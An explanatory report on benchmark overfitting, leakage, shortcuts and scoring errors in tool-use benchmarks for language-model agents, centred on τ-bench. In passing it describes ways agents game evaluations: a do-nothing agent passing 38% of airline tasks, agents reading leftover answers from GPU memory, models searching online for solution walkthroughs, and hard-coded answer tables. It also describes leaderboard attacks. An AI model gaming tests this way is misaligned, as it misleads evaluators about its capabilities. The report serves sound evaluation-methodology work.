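# Benchmark overfitting and missing holdout sets in research on language models that use tools

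## What a tool-use benchmark measures and what its splits are for

A language model on its own only produces text, so developers connect it to tools that let it operate other software, for example to look up a flight or change a reservation. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Tools Anyway?*, define a tool as a function interface to a program that runs outside the model. The model writes the function's name and arguments, the program runs, and the model continues from the result, which is returned as text. A tool-use benchmark is a set of tasks, tools and scoring rules that measures how well a system completes tasks by calling tools.

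Researchers rank models by these scores, and developers use them to decide which changes to keep. In both cases, they assume that a system that does better on the benchmark's tasks will also do better on similar tasks it has never seen. Benchmark overfitting occurs when this assumption fails, so that a gain on the benchmark's own tasks does not carry over to new tasks of the kind it is meant to represent. The risk is high in this field because many tool-use benchmarks have no tasks held out for a final test, so developers tune on the same tasks they later report results on.

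### One task from request to score

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) simulates two customer-service desks, one for an online shop and one for an airline. The airline desk has 50 tasks and a database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The system under test, usually called the agent, receives a policy document with the airline's rules and thirteen tools, six of which can change the database. A second language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent never sees.

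In task 0, the customer, Mia Li, wants to fly one way from New York to Seattle on May 20. According to her hidden instruction, she will not leave before 11 a.m., accepts one stopover, wants the lowest price, has three bags, and would like to pay with her two travel certificates. She does not volunteer these details. The agent asks for her user ID and calls `get_user_details`, which returns her gold membership and her certificates, worth $100 and $250. A call to `search_direct_flight` finds two flights, at 1 a.m. and 6 a.m., and Mia then mentions for the first time that she wants to leave later. `search_onestop_flight` finds four connections through Atlanta. Two leave in the evening, and the cheaper of these costs $255. The airline accepts only one certificate per reservation, so the agent applies the $250 certificate and charges $5 to a credit card. Gold members get three free bags in economy,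 but the agent has to apply that rule itself because the booking tool does not check how many bags the customer should pay for. Mia confirms, and the agent calls `book_reservation`.

Scoring starts when the conversation ends. Each task comes with an annotation of the correct database changes, in this case a single booking with its flights, payments and bags. The reward is a product of two factors, each 0 or 1:

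r = r_action × r_output

The first factor is 1 if the final database matches the annotated goal state exactly. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain every piece of information the annotation lists, such as a refund amount. Mia's task lists none. The agent may search in any order and word its messages in any way. If it books the $261 connection instead, or charges her for one bag, it scores zero.

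Such a comparison is fair only when exactly one end state is correct. Yao and colleagues therefore ran draft tasks with a GPT-4 Turbo agent and reworded the instructions until they saw no ambiguity. They acknowledge that this procedure introduces some bias. They also warn that a reward of 1 does not prove success, because an agent can break the policy by changing an order without asking the customer for confirmation and still leave the database in the correct state.

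The benchmark score is the average reward, and one airline task in a single run accounts for two percentage points. What that average measures depends on the domain. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy document from the prompt, GPT-4o fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on airline tasks but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on retail tasks. The airline score therefore largely measures rule-following, while a model can solve many retail tasks with common sense about shopping. The average also doesn't show how consistently a model solves the same task. GPT-4o solved about 61% of retail tasks on an average attempt, but its chance of solving the same task eight times out of eight was below 25%.

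### Training, validation and test sets

A split divides a benchmark's material into training, validation and test sets. The system learns from the training set. Developers use the validation set to choose between versions of the system. They use the test set, if it is a true holdout, only to compute the final score.

Developers keep validation and test tasks apart because a score used to pick the best version overestimates, on average, that version's true success rate. A version's measured score is s = p + e, where p is its true success rate on all tasks of the relevant kind and e is luck in which tasks were sampled and how the runs went. If developers fix the version before anyone looks at the test tasks, e is zero on average, and s is an unbiased estimate of p. If they instead measure several versions and keep the one with the highest s, they favor versions with a high e as well as a high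 p, so the winner's e is positive on average.

Suppose two versions of an agent each have a 50% chance of passing each of 50 tasks. The better of their two scores will average about 54%, even if nobody has copied an answer and both versions have a true success rate of 50%. The gap is smaller if they tend to pass the same tasks. The score is still a sensible basis for choosing between the two, but it is no longer a reliable estimate of how well the chosen version will do. Developers who choose each new version by its score on the same test set engage in adaptive reuse, and the luck they select for can build up from round to round.

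*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls tuning on the items that one later reports "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in this kind of work. It is official best-practice guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. Evaluations of agents are formally outside its scope, but according to the document, its practices also apply to many of them.

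The network recommends three disjoint sets: two to five items for first experiments, 70–80% of the items for tuning, and 20–30% for the reported evaluation. If a benchmark has no splits, evaluators should create and document their own. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and they leave few evaluation tasks when a benchmark is small. A set of 50 airline tasks would leave 10 to 15 for the final score, each worth roughly seven to ten percentage points.

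What a split can test also depends on whether it divides tasks or tools. All airline tasks in τ-bench share the same thirteen tools, one policy and one database, so a holdout of tasks can only show how a system handles new requests in that setting. Supporting a claim about unfamiliar tools requires a tool-level holdout, in which the tools needed by the test tasks never appear in the development material.

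### Which parts of a system can absorb a benchmark

A tool-use benchmark scores a whole system, and developers can fit at least five parts of that system to the benchmark. What counts as having seen the test is different for each part.

The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, have been exposed to the test if the training data contained test tasks, their answers or transcripts of solved runs. According to Wang and colleagues, training examples of tool use come from human annotators, larger "teacher" models or the model itself. A less obvious case arises when a teacher writes new exercises for the benchmark's own tools, because training then exposes the weights to the test tools but not to any test task.

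A retriever picks a few candidate tools from a large catalog for the model to choose among, because a prompt can hold five or ten tool descriptions but not hundreds. Developers can train a retriever on pairs of a request and its gold tool, the tool that the benchmark marks as correct. Test data has leaked into the training if those pairs include test requests or, when the claim concerns new tools, any request whose gold tool is a test tool. Including test tools in the catalog is not leakage, because the retriever can only return tools that are in the catalog.

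Worked examples in the prompt show the model a request and its solution. If an example comes from the test tasks, the prompt contains the answer to that task, as happened with one scaffold for τ-bench.

Some systems also keep notes from one task to the next. If the notes come from an earlier attempt at the same tasks, the test has leaked into them, and the problem is worse if they record which attempts passed. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends clearing all leftover data before each task. It cites KernelBench, a benchmark for writing graphics-processor code, where agents could read correct answers left in the processor's memory.

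The scaffold consists of the prompts, tool interfaces and control code around a model; many papers of 2026 call it a harness. Its code is the hardest part to judge for overfitting. Suppose a developer reads the failed airline runs, notices that the agent keeps applying two certificates, and adds a check that blocks this. Because the developer chose the check by looking at test failures, the new score on those tasks is no longer an unbiased estimate, even though the code contains no test task and the rule is correct and may well help real customers. The same holds if a program rewrites the scaffold.

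### Overfitting, leakage, contamination, shortcuts and scoring errors

Several faults can inflate or distort a score, and a hidden test set prevents only some of them. A developer can overfit without seeing the answers. For example, someone who tries thirty wordings of a prompt on the 50 airline tasks and keeps the highest-scoring one has overfitted if it does no better than the others on new requests.

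Leakage means that test material, or information that reveals it, reaches the system through training data, prompts, memory or search. In 2025 Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, described models that searched the internet for walkthroughs of the security exercises they had to solve, which they called "solution contamination". This report uses "contamination" more narrowly, to mean leakage through a model's training data. For example, Yao and colleagues printed Mia Li's hidden instruction, the annotated booking and a complete successful conversation in the appendix of their τ-bench paper, so training a model on that paper exposes it to the answer to her task.

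A shortcut is a way to score on a benchmark that would not work on the real task it stands for. In τ-bench, some airline customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the agent should leave the database unchanged. An agent that returns empty responses also leaves it unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. The weakness remains in the successor, τ²-bench, where *Veritas* (2026) identifies 24 airline tasks on which doing nothing scores the same as a correct run. A holdout does not help here, because the shortcut works just as well on unseen tasks.

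In a plain scoring error, the system does nothing unusual but the verdict is wrong. The broadest check on tool-use benchmarks is *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026). Three experts read complete records of 496 task runs and decided whether the agent had done what the user wanted. They disagreed with the official verdict in 92 of them (18.5%). The audit covered τ²-bench's retail tasks, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), and two benchmarks built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools.

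| Benchmark | Basis of the verdict | Runs reviewed | Disagreements | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench retail | Final database and checks on messages | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | Language model as judge | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | Function calls and simulator state | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | Language model as judge | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |

The errors included both wrongful failures and wrongful passes. One customer canceled two reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the run failed because the answer key gave $1,628, which included the canceled trips. (The audit lists this case under retail although it concerns flights, which is a reason for caution about the retail rate.) In another run, the customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent passed the conversation to a human without calling the return tool,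 but the run passed. Eight of the eleven τ²-bench errors were wrongful failures and three were wrongful passes, so correcting them would raise that agent's score by about 4.5 points.

Scores on LiveMCPBench ranged from 57.9% to 76.8% over 23 complete runs of one unchanged setup. Variation in the agent's behavior accounts for part of this range, but the judging model also writes new criteria each time. If a developer keeps the best of several such runs, its higher score is mostly due to luck.

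The audit has limits. It used only one agent model per benchmark, and a different agent would make different mistakes for the scoring to miss. Vaghasiya and colleagues also present their own benchmark as a remedy. However, *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) also found scoring errors. It compared τ²-bench's verdicts with human labels for 120 airline and retail conversations and estimated 82% agreement on whether the agent had handled the task correctly, with 7.0% of runs wrongly passed and 11.2% wrongly failed. The two human annotators agreed with each other on only 84% before they settled their differences, so part of the gap exists because the question is hard to judge. Replacing the database comparison with a language model that reads the conversation made the scoring less accurate. The study's main judge model agreed with the human labels on 58% of runs and passed all eleven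 in which the agent had made a forbidden change to the database.

Scoring errors are separate from overfitting, but a developer can overfit an agent to them. *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a leaderboard page from Princeton University, reports known faults in 24 of the 50 tasks. The page for the 26 remaining tasks, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, gives examples of the faults, including answer keys with cancellations that the policy forbids. An agent that follows the policy fails such a task. A developer who adjusts the agent until it passes has fitted it to the error, which raises the score but makes the service worse. The current version, Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, contains corrections to the airline, retail and telecom tasks, many of them from outside audits.

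## Statistical theory: how much reusing one test set can raise a score

In the earlier example, reporting the better of two equally good agents on 50 tasks inflated the score by about four points on average. The inflation grows with the number of versions tested and shrinks as the number of tasks increases. A simple formula gives its size if the developer fixes the list of versions in advance, but it can be several times larger when the developer chooses each version based on earlier scores. Researchers who checked heavily reused benchmarks between 2019 and 2024 found less overfitting than the theory allows, but those benchmarks differed from tool-use benchmarks in important ways.

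### The best of several equal versions

Suppose a developer scores k versions on n tasks, and every version has the same true success rate p. The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in one score, is

σ = √(p(1 − p)/n)

At p = 0.5 and n = 50 this is 7.1 percentage points. The random errors roughly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), so each score is about p + σZ, where Z is a draw from the standard normal distribution. The highest score belongs to the version with the highest of the k draws. If m(k) is the expected value of that highest draw, then

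expected excess ≈ m(k) × σ

The table gives the result in percentage points for a true rate of 50% and independent scores.

| Versions (k) | m(k) | 50 tasks | 500 tasks | 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.2 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 13.2 | 4.2 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 17.7 | 5.6 | 1.3 |

The best of 20 versions on 50 tasks therefore looks about 13 points better than it is. Trying 100 versions instead of 20 adds less than five points to this excess. The excess is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so it takes about 8,700 tasks to bring the figure for 20 versions below one point. Scores vary less near the top of the scale, so at a true rate of 90% the best of 20 versions on 50 tasks looks about 7 points better than it is.

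In practice, some versions are better than others, so luck accounts for less of the winner's lead. If the true rates vary as much as the random errors do, the best of 20 scores on 50 tasks is about 19 points above the group's average, and half of that lead is real. The developer is right to choose the top scorer, but its score overstates its true success rate by about 9 points.

The table also assumes independent scores, which is unrealistic when all versions attempt the same tasks, since an easy sample of tasks raises every score together. If any two scores have correlation ρ, the score of version i is

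sᵢ = p + σ(√ρ · C + √(1 − ρ) · Zᵢ)

where C is the luck that all versions share and Zᵢ is the luck of version i alone. C is zero on average and has no influence on which version wins, so selection acts only on the last term. The expected excess becomes √(1 − ρ) × m(k) × σ. With ρ = 0.75 it halves, and the best of 20 on 50 tasks looks 6.6 points too good.

Such correlations can be strong. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 models on ImageNet, a large benchmark for classifying photographs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. For equally accurate models, this agreement corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6, which cuts the excess by a little over a third.

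Versions of one scaffold probably share many errors too, but agents also behave differently from run to run. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran one unchanged setup on LiveMCPBench 23 times, and its scores spread over about 19 points. With 95 tasks and a pass rate of about 67%, 23 fully independent scores would spread about as widely. The observed range therefore gives no sign that correlation made the scores more stable, though a range is a rough measure and the judging model's changing criteria contributed to this one.

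### Why adaptive reuse can do worse

For a fixed list of versions, the largest error grows in proportion to √(log k / n), so lengthening the list adds little error. Mania and colleagues note that with adaptive reuse, the error can grow in proportion to √(k/n). This is because a developer who looks at each score can combine many changes that raised the score by chance, rather than pick a single version that scored well by chance.

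Suppose an agent passes half of 50 tasks, and its developer tries ten edits to the prompt, none of which changes the true success rate. Each edit reverses the outcomes of a different four tasks, and each of those tasks had an independent 50% chance of having passed before. If the developer keeps only the best edit, the score rises by 5.8 points on average. Keeping every edit that raised the score adds 15 points on average, for a reported score of about 65%. Real edits overlap and interact, so their gains would not simply add up.

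*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses random data to show how reusing a holdout set can raise a score. The training and holdout sets each had 10,000 examples, and each example had 10,000 random variables and a random label. A simulated analyst kept the variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. No classifier can be expected to predict random labels correctly more than 50% of the time, but this one scored over 63% on the holdout set. Picking the best of 10,000 independent classifiers from a fixed list would have given an expected score of about 52%.

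*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows that a contestant can exploit the same effect without any training data. The contestant submits random lists of answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each question. The remaining lists match the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. In a simulation with 4,000 questions on the public leaderboard and 8,000 others, this method strongly inflated the public score, while accuracy on the other questions stayed near 50%.

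### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to use one holdout many times. The developer can study the training set freely, but can query the holdout, for example for the success rate of a new version, only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. Thresholdout computes the average on each set. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold plus some random noise, it returns the training average, so the developer learns only that they roughly agree. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering queries. The method of adding noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without revealing any single record.

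The proof guarantees that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the true value until the budget runs out. The number of queries can grow exponentially with the holdout size n, as long as fewer than roughly n² of them overfit. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout removed the inflation. In a second experiment, where 20 variables carried real information, the analyst still found a good classifier.

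The guarantee needs far more tasks than tool-use benchmarks have. With the constants in the proof, answering 20 queries to within 10 points, with 95% confidence and a budget of one, requires about 1.1 million holdout tasks. Dwork and colleagues did not intend these worst-case constants for direct use, and their experiment worked with 10,000 examples and a threshold of 4 points. But 50 tasks are too few for that threshold. Even if an agent has never seen either set, its average scores on 50 training tasks and 50 holdout tasks will often differ by 10 points by chance, so noise would soon use up the budget.

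### The Ladder leaderboard

Blum and Hardt solved the narrower problem of running a leaderboard, which has to show each contestant's best result accurately but does not need an accurate score for every submission. Their algorithm, the Ladder, compares each new submission with the contestant's previous best. If the new score is better by more than a set step, the leaderboard displays it, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise the displayed score does not change. With a step of one point, the displayed score can rise at most about a hundred times, however many submissions there are, so it reveals little about the hidden answers.

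Whatever strategy a contestant follows, the error in the displayed best score is, with high probability, at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). No leaderboard can reduce this error below the order of √(log k / n). A second variant needs no preset step size and displays a new score only if the improvement exceeds the standard error of the difference between the two submissions.

The Ladder withstood the majority-vote attack in simulation. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a machine-learning contest on Kaggle and got nearly the same ranking as the original leaderboard. Because that contest had shown little overfitting, the replay is evidence that the Ladder does not distort an ordinary contest. The evidence that it protects against overfitting comes from the simulated attack.

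The Ladder loses most of its value on small test sets. For 20 submissions on 50 tasks at 95% confidence, its guarantee allows an error of more than 80 points, whatever step size is used. The variant without a preset step would still run, but at success rates near 50% and ρ = 0.75 it would require a gain of more than five points, so it would hide every improvement of one or two tasks.

A contestant can also defeat the Ladder. Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions*, simulated a contest with 120 cases, about a third of them on the leaderboard, and 1,000 variables unrelated to the outcome. The attacker submitted one model per variable, noted which one last improved the displayed score, added that variable to the model and started again. After ten rounds, the displayed error had fallen to about 0.4, although the expected error on new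 cases was close to 1. The attack requires unlimited submissions. As a remedy, Chaibub Neto and colleagues display an average over random resamples of the test cases instead of the score itself. Multiple accounts also weaken the Ladder. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data it needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds.

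### What researchers found on heavily reused benchmarks

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same two test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost ten years. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They drew the images from the original sources and repeated the original labeling procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new images was 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet.

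But the rankings hardly changed. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5% and stayed first, while a much older method fell from 85.6% to 73.1% and stayed 31st. Each additional point on the old test corresponded to 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 points for ImageNet. Later models had gone through more rounds of tuning, so growing overfitting should have made them lose more than earlier models, but they lost less.

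Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. To test how much image selection affects scores, they built three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of photographs. The sets differed in how many annotators had matched each photograph to its category. Compared with the original test, average accuracy changed by −11.8, −3.2 and +2.1 points. They acknowledge that the rankings would look just as stable if reuse had inflated all models' scores by the same amount, which leaves a gap in their argument.

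*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, also from 2019, avoids the problem of harder images by studying Kaggle competitions. Kaggle splits each test set into a public part, whose scores contestants see during the competition, and a private part that decides the final ranking. The split is usually random, so a gap between the two scores points to overfitting or chance. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. For the 34 that used plain accuracy, the average gaps were centered on zero and mostly lay within two points in either direction. Among the top tenth of submissions, the gaps were somewhat larger but typically still below or around one point. A finer statistical test found more large gaps than chance would produce in most of the competitions they examined closely, so some overfitting probably occurred,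 with little practical effect.

Five of the 34 competitions had much larger gaps, and the researchers found that each had a small test set or a split that was not truly random. They suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive reuse, which is close to the 8,700 that the selection formula gives for 20 versions.

Small test sets did not always lead to large gaps. One competition listed in the appendix of Roelofs and colleagues' paper had only 50 public and 50 private examples and received 1,770 submissions, but it is not among the five with large gaps. The most popular competition, on predicting voting outcomes, received 35,247 submissions and came closest to the pattern expected without overfitting. The main text gives its public test set as 249,344 examples, but the appendix gives 696. If the appendix is right, a test set of a few hundred examples showed little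 sign of overfitting despite very heavy reuse.

Individual contestants can still overfit badly. In a Kaggle contest on detecting the Higgs boson, one team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. It finished first on the public leaderboard and eighth on the private one, according to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020). A fall in rank is weaker evidence of overfitting than a fall in score, though, because small random differences can reorder contestants when many have nearly equal scores. Roelofs and colleagues did not analyze ranks for this reason.

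Later work repeats these comparisons only in part. *MS MARCO* (2021), a benchmark for ranking search results, rescored its leaderboard on private queries, and the top public run had an expected rank of third or fourth, depending on the measure. There were only 45 private queries, so chance could explain the fall. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on Kaggle contests, reports that submissions sometimes overfit the public leaderboard and therefore compares agents with the private one. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) presents the competitions with the largest average gaps, but these extreme cases cannot show how common such gaps are.

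The closest replication for language models is *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024). It tests models on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote in the style of GSM8k, a public set of grade-school math problems. The study took more care than the image studies to rule out a difference in difficulty between the two sets. When annotators tried to pick the one new problem out of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 GSM8k problems. Two models whose training data predates GSM8k did about equally well on both sets.

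Some models nevertheless scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems in GSM1k. The Phi and Mistral families lost accuracy in almost every size and release, while the leading models of the time from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic lost little or nothing. The GSM8k ranking therefore favored some families over others, unlike the ImageNet ranking. Several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard also did substantially worse on GSM1k. Even the models with large losses could still solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but solved more than half of them.

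Contamination explains part of the losses. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the GSM8k test problems tended to lose more, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. GSM1k is therefore weaker evidence about adaptive reuse than the Kaggle study, but it shows that exposure to test material can change a comparison between models.

### Whether the reassurance carries over to tool use

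The test sets in the reassuring image studies were much larger than those of typical agent benchmarks. The reused ImageNet test set has 50,000 images. Mania and colleagues calculated that if a fixed list of 257,397 models were scored on it, there would still be a 95% chance that every score was within one point of the model's true accuracy. On 50 tasks, a single score has a standard error of seven points. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) reports that agent benchmarks typically have a few hundred samples. Three of the five Kaggle competitions with large gaps also had between 300 and 500 test examples in total.

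Small test sets make rankings as well as scores less reliable, because some developers tune more than others. Suppose one team runs an agent once on 50 tasks, while another tries 20 versions of an equally good agent and reports the best score. The second team will lead by about 13 points on average if the scores are independent, or by about 7 if ρ = 0.75. On ImageNet, the corresponding lead would be less than half a point.

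Scaffolds also give developers more freedom than image classifiers did. Recht and colleagues suggest that reusing the ImageNet test set did little harm partly because researchers were choosing from a limited class of models. Researchers usually train a network on a fixed training set, and few networks trained this way do much better on the test images than on new ones. A scaffold contains ordinary program code, so a developer can write anything into it, including the test answers.

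In the extreme case, the code is a lookup table that stores the answer to every test task. Kapoor and colleagues point out that such a table could in principle score 100% on many agent benchmarks. For the airline tasks in τ-bench, it would need 50 entries. When the customer Mia Li gives her user ID, the program would find her entry and book the stored flights with the stored payments. It would not search for connections or apply any airline rule, so it could do nothing for a customer who is not in the table.

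The selection formula does not cover this case, because it describes luck among versions that developers wrote without using the test answers. An agent with a true success rate of 50% on every task would pass all 50 by luck about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, but if a developer copies the answers into the code, the agent can pass them all on the first attempt. A larger test set offers little protection, because a table of 5,000 answers is no harder to write than a table of 50 if the answers are public. Such a table would fail on hidden test tasks.

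Kapoor and colleagues consider overfitting a much more serious problem for agents than contamination, because developers can program knowledge of the test tasks directly into an agent, while contamination only exposes a model to them during training. Anyone who reads the code would recognize a full lookup table of answers, so milder forms are the greater danger in practice. A rule that a developer adds after reading a failed run may fix a general weakness or only that one task, and it can be hard to tell which from the code.

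Some of the protection may still apply. Blum and Hardt suggest that analysts who use a test set only to check whether a new version clearly beats the previous best are in effect following the Ladder, and many agent developers may work this way. The Kaggle results also show that a test set can remain useful after thousands of submissions when contestants see only their scores. Developers who read the tasks, the answer keys and the transcripts of failed runs learn much more than that, so how well their gains carry over to new tasks has to be measured directly, for example by comparing validation and test scores when a program searches for better scaffolds.

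## Surveys of benchmark documents: what is held out and what is not

A holdout can expose a table of stored answers, because such a table fails on tasks its author has never seen. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues checked the papers and repositories of 17 agent benchmarks and found that five had a suitable holdout. They extended the survey to 33 benchmarks for the 2025 journal version, and eight had one. Seven of the 33 clearly test tool use, and none of those seven has a suitable holdout.

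### Four levels of generality

Whether a holdout is suitable depends on what the benchmark is supposed to measure. Kapoor and colleagues start from the principle that the more general an agent is meant to be, the more the held-out material should differ from the material used in development. They distinguish four levels. In their terms, a "task" is a kind of work, such as booking flights, and a "domain" is a broad area, such as web browsing or tool use. (τ-bench uses "domain" more narrowly, for its airline and retail desks.)

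A distribution-specific benchmark covers one kind of work in one fixed form, such as grade-school math problems from the United States. It needs to hold out only more samples from the same source. For the airline desk in τ-bench, the held-out samples would be new customers with new requests, served with the same thirteen tools under the same policy.

A task-specific benchmark also covers one kind of work, but the conditions of that work may change. An agent that books flights is not very useful if it breaks when the website changes its layout, so the holdout should contain samples from a shifted distribution. PPNL, a benchmark for planning paths on a grid, tests agents on grid sizes and obstacle counts that differ from those in training. The airline desk could hold out a version with a different baggage rule or a renamed tool.

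A domain-general benchmark is meant to measure whether an agent can do any kind of work in an area, so it has to hold out whole kinds of work. Mind2Web, a benchmark for web agents, holds out all websites in two of its top-level categories, Information and Service. For a tool-use benchmark at this level, developers might build agents on airline and retail customer service tasks, then test them on banking tasks. If the bank had its own tools, this would also be a tool-level holdout.

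A fully general benchmark covers several domains and would have to hold out at least one of them entirely. Kapoor and colleagues doubt whether anyone needs such benchmarks, since a collection of domain-general ones might serve the same purpose better.

| Level | What should be held out | Suitable holdouts, 2024 | Suitable holdouts, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | Samples from the same distribution | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
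| Task-specific | Samples from a shifted distribution | 3 of 6 | 4 of 10 |
| Domain-general | Kinds of task | 1 of 8 | 3 of 18 |
| Fully general | Domains | 0 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Total | | 5 of 17 | 8 of 33 |

The journal version keeps all 17 original benchmarks and adds 16. The number with no holdout and no announced plan for one rose from 7 of 17 to 17 of 33, so 10 of the 16 additions had neither.

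### How firm the counts are

Because building a holdout takes time and money, Kapoor and colleagues also gave credit to developers who had only said they intended to create a suitable one. Fewer suitable holdouts may therefore have existed at the time than the table indicates.

They did not give the same credit for a plan to add tasks. The developers of τ-bench had announced new domains and tasks, and those of MINT, a benchmark for solving problems with tools, new tasks and tools. Both still count among the seven benchmarks without a holdout or a plan for one. This is reasonable, because once new tasks are public, model developers can tune on them as easily as on old ones. Counting planned expansions as planned holdouts would reduce the seven to five.

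Many benchmark papers do not state how general a claim their scores should support, so Kapoor and colleagues had to judge each benchmark's level of generality from its description. Their choice of level matters for the eight benchmarks with an unsuitable holdout, but not for the 17 with no holdout, which fail at every level. TravelPlanner, for example, holds out travel requests similar to those in its training set. That would be enough for a distribution-specific benchmark, but Kapoor and colleagues classed it as task-specific and would want requests with new cities, budgets and constraints.

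The journal version's list of benchmarks also differs slightly from its summary. The list has nine task-specific and nineteen domain-general entries, while the summary has ten and eighteen. According to the list, both distribution-specific benchmarks hold out samples from the same distribution, but the summary counts only one. Counting both would raise the total from eight to nine.

A more serious limitation is how Kapoor and colleagues chose the benchmarks. They took them from three existing collections, a 2024 workshop and their own reading. A quarter of these benchmarks had a suitable holdout, but the selection method means this share should not be treated as an estimate for agent benchmarks in general, especially those published since the survey.

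For tool use, the relevant entries in the journal version are these:

| Benchmark | Level | Held out | What Kapoor and colleagues would hold out |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | Domain-general | Nothing | Unseen desks with new tools |
| MINT | Domain-general | Nothing | Tools for unseen types of task |
| ToolSandbox | Domain-general | Nothing | Unseen categories of scenario |
| TaskBench | Domain-general | Nothing | Tasks built from other sources of tools |
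| WorkBench | Domain-general | Nothing | An unseen database or environment |
| MMAU | Fully general | Nothing | Areas outside the benchmark |
| GAIA | Fully general | 300 questions | Question types that need new tools |

GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, is the only one with a holdout. Kapoor and colleagues could not tell whether its 300 held-out questions differ in kind from the others, so they counted them as a holdout of similar samples. That type of holdout is too weak for a benchmark at the highest level.

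Kapoor and colleagues think benchmark developers should be responsible for preventing shortcuts, because designing one benchmark well is easier than inspecting every agent run on it. They concede that no developer can foresee every way real conditions might shift, and ask only that developers identify the most likely shifts and, ideally, keep the test set secret.

### How the τ-bench splits developed

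τ-bench came out in June 2024 with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. The survey's verdict that it had no held-out set fits the airline desk, but retail is less clear. *Trajectory2Gym* (2026), which generates practice conversations for training tool-using agents, follows the data partitions released with each environment. For retail, it trains and evaluates on separate tasks. For the airline, it builds its training conversations from the same 50 public tasks on which it later scores the agent, and only the dialogues are new.

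An agent trained this way may see the task with Mia Li and her two certificates many times before the evaluation. She may phrase her answers differently then, but the correct booking stays the same. *Trajectory2Gym* describes this as a "seen-task" setting and does not present the airline score as evidence of performance on new tasks. A reader who sees only the score in a comparison table could easily miss that the tasks were not new to the agent.

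The successor, τ²-bench, followed on June 10, 2025, according to Barres, one of its developers. It added a telecom desk with 114 tasks, sampled from 2,285 possible combinations of faults. Its maintainers at Sierra later added standard training and test splits for reinforcement learning. *SENTINEL* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used the splits for retail (74 training and 40 test tasks) and airline (30 training and 20 test tasks).

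A third set, called "base", contains all the tasks and is the default. In its code repository, Sierra tells users to run base when they evaluate an agent without training it, so that their scores remain comparable with earlier ones. But the airline's 30 training and 20 test tasks add up to the original 50, so base apparently includes every task that a system may have been trained on.

Including training tasks in the score can reverse a comparison between agents. Suppose a trained agent passes 80% of the 30 airline tasks it was trained on and 50% of the 20 test tasks, while an untrained agent passes 60% of both. The trained agent leads by eight points on the base split, which combines the two sets (68% to 60%), but trails by ten points on the test split.

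Comparing the trained agent's test score with the untrained agent's published base score is also unreliable, because the two scores come from different sets of tasks. If an agent passes 25 of the 50 airline tasks, its score on a random 20 of them will typically differ from 50% by about nine points. A fair comparison needs both agents' results on the same 20 test tasks. Those tasks are part of base, so the untrained agent does not need a new run if its results for individual tasks are available.

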